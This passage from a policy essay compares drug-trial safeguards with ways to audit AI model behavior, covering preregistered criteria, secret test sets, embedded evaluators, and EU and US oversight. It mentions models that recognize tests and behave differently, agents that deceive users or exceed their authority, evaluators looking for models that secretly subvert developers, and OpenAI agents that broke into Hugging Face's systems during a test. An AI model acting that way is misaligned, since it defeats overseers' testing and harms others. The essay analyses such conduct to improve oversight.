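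Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which involves more access and less trust in the company's statements, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. For now, an audit could more easily catch a developer that carelessly departs from its plan than one that hides its runs.

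A developer can also weaken an audit by choosing a lenient auditor, narrowing the scope, or controlling what the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues say that developers already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

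They also want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, not just check the ones a company has selected. This would help determine whether a criterion is any good, which a date stamp can't show. But an auditor who reads the model's responses before deciding what counts as a failure is also applying a post hoc standard. Auditors have their own reasons to prefer certain results, such as keeping a client or finding something newsworthy, so they too should register their grading rules before testing.

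## Which trial safeguards do not carry over

Even if an AI developer adopted all six safeguards, its published failure rates would be weaker evidence than the result of a well-run drug trial. People disagree about what correct behavior is. Developers train their models on the same rules they test them against, and they constantly see how their models behave. In the US and the EU, a developer can release a model without a regulator's approval.

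### Correct behavior is partly a value judgment

Whether a patient died during a trial doesn't depend on the sponsor's opinion, but an AI model's failure rate depends much more on opinion. Kaur points out that a harm rate reflects the model, the scoring rule, the way evaluators provoke the behavior, and the threats they have in mind. Setting the scoring rule before testing doesn't make it neutral. For example, a developer that thinks an agent should never refuse a paying customer can preregister that view, test its agent honestly, and report an excellent score.

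But the contrast with medicine is smaller than it looks. A depression score also depends on judgment, because psychiatrists chose the symptoms on the Hamilton scale and how many points each is worth. And some AI behavior is easy to measure once the rule is clear. For example, people can agree that an agent wrote to a regulator even if they disagree about whether it should have. Most of the value judgment is in choosing what to count as a failure, and drug companies make a similar choice when they pick an outcome to measure.

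#### Flattering choices made in advance

A sponsor can follow every rule on prespecification and still design a trial that is likely to favor its drug, for example by choosing a surrogate outcome that the drug is known to improve. Kaur notes that a surrogate must predict the outcome that matters in the patients concerned to support a claim about that outcome.

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, funded by the US government, tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats had already subsided on the drugs, so the treatment had worked by that measure before the comparison with placebo began. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide,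 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A company could have preregistered "fewer irregular beats" as its outcome, reported it faithfully, and had a positive trial of drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

Another way is to choose a weak comparator, meaning a rival treatment, or a dose of it, that the sponsor's drug can easily beat. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the reported result favored the sponsor's own drug, though the drugs can't all be better than each other. Heres and colleagues identified doses and entry criteria as possible sources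 of bias, and a sponsor can set both in the protocol. They also identified selective reporting, so design doesn't explain the whole 90%.

AI developers have the same options. A developer could preregister its model's refusal rate on crude requests for dangerous information, which most models reliably refuse, and treat that rate as a surrogate for safety in use. It could also compare a new model only with the weakest of its earlier models.

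#### Outcomes agreed outside the company

Medicine's partial remedy is the core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial for a given condition should measure and report. Researchers, doctors and, increasingly, patients agree on the list, so no single sponsor controls it. The set for rheumatoid arthritis, which dates from the early 1990s, includes swollen joints, pain and disability. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson (2017) found that about four in five registered drug trials for the disease planned to measure the full set. In those trials, a company whose drug reduces swelling but not disability would have to measure both.

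The remedy is partial because the sponsor still chooses the primary outcome and the comparator. The list of outcomes also depends on who draws it up. The original arthritis set left out fatigue. Patients began attending the experts' meetings in 2002 and said fatigue was one of their main problems. The experts later recommended measuring it too.

AI developers are starting to write common standards themselves. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Under the accord, the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is like letting drug companies agree on a core outcome set among themselves. Common standards would prevent any one company from choosing its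 own measures, but the companies could still all leave out a measure on which they all do badly.

A more credible group would include users, outside researchers, and people affected by what AI agents do. Its members could probably agree that every developer should report how often its agents deceive users or exceed their authority. They are less likely to agree on whether an agent should report a crime. For that question, they could ask developers to publish how often the agent responded in each way, as in the 200-run example, instead of a single pass rate. Readers could then judge for themselves which responses were wrong.

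### The specification is also a training target

A drug company can't use the trial protocol to make a drug work better, but an AI developer can train a model to follow the specification and keep training until it passes. The model may then have learned little beyond how to handle the test. A dated copy of the criterion would not reveal this, because the criterion never changed. Kaur therefore argues that a pass should be evidence of a real safety property rather than "of having learned to pass."

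Developers write a specification so that they can train a model to follow it. If training for honesty makes a model honest everywhere, nobody should object that the developer aimed for a good score. Drug companies also develop molecules to improve a particular measure, as they did with the heart rhythm drugs. Training toward a criterion is a problem only when it improves the test score more than it improves behavior elsewhere.

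Outsiders can detect that gap if the principles are public and the test cases are secret. Suppose a developer publishes its rules and 200 sample scenarios, and an outside body keeps another 200 of the same kind secret. After training, the model fails 4 of the published scenarios (2%) and 28 of the secret ones (14%). Chance would almost never produce a gap that large between two equally difficult sets. The 14% is the better estimate of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Anyone can still read the rules and argue that they are bad.

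Secret scenarios lose some of their value each time a developer learns its score. Imagine that staff submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 15%, for 200 independent runs each. By chance, the rates will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

On average, the best of the 20 versions will fail about 10% of the scenarios. If the developer releases that version and publishes that figure, the figure will understate the failure rate by a third, even though nobody at the company has seen any of the scenarios. The outside body should therefore limit the number of attempts or retest the chosen version on new scenarios.

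#### What secrecy costs

Outsiders who can't read the test scenarios can't tell whether they are realistic, whether they cover the whole rule, or whether the grader made mistakes. Gringras found the errors in his own scoring by reading responses alongside their scores, which outsiders can't do when the test is secret. They have to trust whoever keeps the test. If the developer keeps it, secrecy removes much of the benefit of publishing the rules, because the developer decides privately what the rules mean in each case.

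Having an outside body keep the scenarios reduces the problem. It could publish a random sample of them with graded responses, and release the rest once it stops using them. Critics could then find the faults, but perhaps a year after people had relied on the score.

#### Models that recognize a test

A drug also acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Kaur argues that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, evaluators can learn only so much from adding tests, because every result reflects that strategy. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't solve this, since a model can recognize a test it has never seen.

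Evaluators could avoid this problem by examining how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI has agreed to let the evaluation company Apollo Research do some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work, in which Apollo gets access to selected unreleased models, relevant training data, and records of changes to training. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developer. Evaluators with similar access could also check whether staff had trained a model on the cases used to test it.

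### There is no single unblinding

Unblinding happens on a known date, so outsiders can ask whether a drug company chose its outcome measure before or after that date. AI developers have no such date, because their staff read a model's responses during training, use the model in their own work, and receive complaints from the public after release. By the time developers write a rule, they have usually seen an earlier model follow or break a similar one.

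Developers may have a duty to change a rule before a test ends. Suppose a specification requires a model to keep users' confidences, and the model tells no one when a user describes a plan to poison a relative. The developer should rewrite the rule that day. If it had promised not to change its criteria until the test ended, keeping that promise could lead to someone's death.

When a monitoring committee stops a clinical trial early because of harm, the investigators still report the primary outcome they had planned. A developer could likewise correct a harmful rule in the product at once and still publish that version's results under the rule it had fixed beforehand, since only the measure for one published rate has to stay the same.

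#### Freezing the criteria for each release

In the simplest version, the developer would fix the specification, the grading instructions, and the method for choosing scenarios before testing a new model. It could use everything it learned from the previous model. Once testing started, any change to the criteria would apply only to the next release or appear in the report as an addition beside the original result.

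This is close to the two-stage approach that Evans allows in very large trials. But in AI the second stage is less independent of the first, because a developer's next model often resembles its last one. If staff notice that their models rarely flatter users but often exaggerate their own success, they can write a strict rule about flattery and a loose one about exaggeration, and expect the next model to pass. The freeze would stop staff from changing the rules after seeing the new results, but not from predicting those results when they write the rules.

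Setting the criteria just before public release may also be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers the deeper kind of evaluation the paper recommends, so it has an interest in the argument. But the paper is right that criteria fixed just before release can't govern what a model does inside the company months earlier.

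Models also change after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, and review the system again after major releases or serious incidents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for releases.

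Developers would do better to freeze the criteria for each round of testing, including rounds during training and before staff start using a model internally. They could still revise the criteria between rounds. The first report under new criteria should also give the result under the old ones, to stop a company from calling every small update a new round in order to switch to easier criteria. This approach can work for published failure rates, but it can't recreate a blinded trial, because the people who write the criteria will always know a good deal about how their models behave.

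### Few bodies can block an AI model

A regulator can refuse to approve a drug that fails its planned outcome, but if an AI model fails its developer's test, the developer can usually rewrite the test and release the model anyway. A criterion dated before the results is therefore only a promise by the developer unless someone else can block the release. The table compares drug approval with the arrangements for AI as they stood in December 2026.

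| | Who can keep the product off the market | If the criterion changed after the results |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The FDA, by refusing approval | Reviewers can check the original outcome and refuse |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | The European Commission, by stepping in | It can demand documents, run its own tests, and fine a company that misleads it |
| White House accord | Only the company itself | An auditor may tell the company's board |
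| Embedded evaluators | Only the company itself | The evaluators may be able to publish what they found |

#### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for these models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

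The AI Act doesn't forbid developers from changing their own behavior criteria, so a change alone would not be grounds for a recall. The Commission's investigative powers are more useful. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require a company to provide the documents needed to show that it complies with the Act, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It could therefore request a developer's old and new grading instructions where these bear on a serious risk, and then run a test that doesn't depend on either.

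The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

The main difference from drug approval is that an AI model can stay on the market until the Commission acts against it, while a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. The Commission also has few people to build a case. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

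Acting late matters less for some AI models than for drugs. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within hours, but a drug company can't take back doses that patients have already swallowed. Switching a model off doesn't undo harm it has already done, and a developer can't switch off copies that people have downloaded.

#### The White House accord

The US has no equivalent power over general-purpose models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for government scrutiny of the most capable models before release, but it is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined an accord, also voluntary, with four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and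 an independent committee of the board.

The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended," but the accord lets each company decide what it intends. If staff loosen a criterion after a bad result, the controls may still operate as intended under the new one, and the auditor could truthfully say so. A careful auditor might mention the change to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure problems are fixed. But the accord doesn't require the company to tell the public or delay the release.

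The companies also have a lot of freedom to choose who checks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

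In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could start work a month before the standards are due. An auditor who wanted to prevent standards from being set after the results would need to record the existing criteria on arrival and compare them with the later version.

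#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice a changed criterion more easily than any outside reader, because they could read the drafts and talk to the staff who wrote them. They can't block a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish.

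Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports, only the removal of confidential information.

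Financial ties also cast doubt on evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

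On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's terms, which he quotes, are detailed enough to examine how they would apply to a changed criterion. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

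Suppose an Apollo researcher finds two dated versions of a grading rule, with a set of bad results in between. Apollo could report this unless OpenAI claimed the details were confidential, and even then Apollo could say that something was missing. But suppose the only evidence is an employee's admission in conversation that the team changed the rule to get a better score. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In Study 329, some of the best evidence of motive came from a company scientist's testimony, and the terms make this kind of evidence the hardest to publish.

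The agreement resembles a trial protocol in one respect. Before the results were available, OpenAI published the four claims that Apollo will assess, including "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims like these. Neither side can now quietly replace a claim that fails, but the wording still leaves room for interpretation. Another claim is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion, and OpenAI and Apollo could disagree about whether a test that did elicit it was fair. They should settle what would count against each claim before Apollo looks at the evidence.

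#### Buyers and insurers

A regulator needs a sound criterion as well as the power to refuse, as the aspirin case suggests. A badly chosen criterion for AI behavior would do more damage if a regulator enforced it than it does in a company's own report.

Like regulators, buyers can refuse a product, and insurers can refuse to cover it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the most capable AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. They also want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to government to carry explicit cover for those risks. A health service could refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had compared its failure rates with criteria the developer filed before testing. This wouldn't keep the model off the market, but the developer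 would lose a sale if it changed the criteria without saying so.
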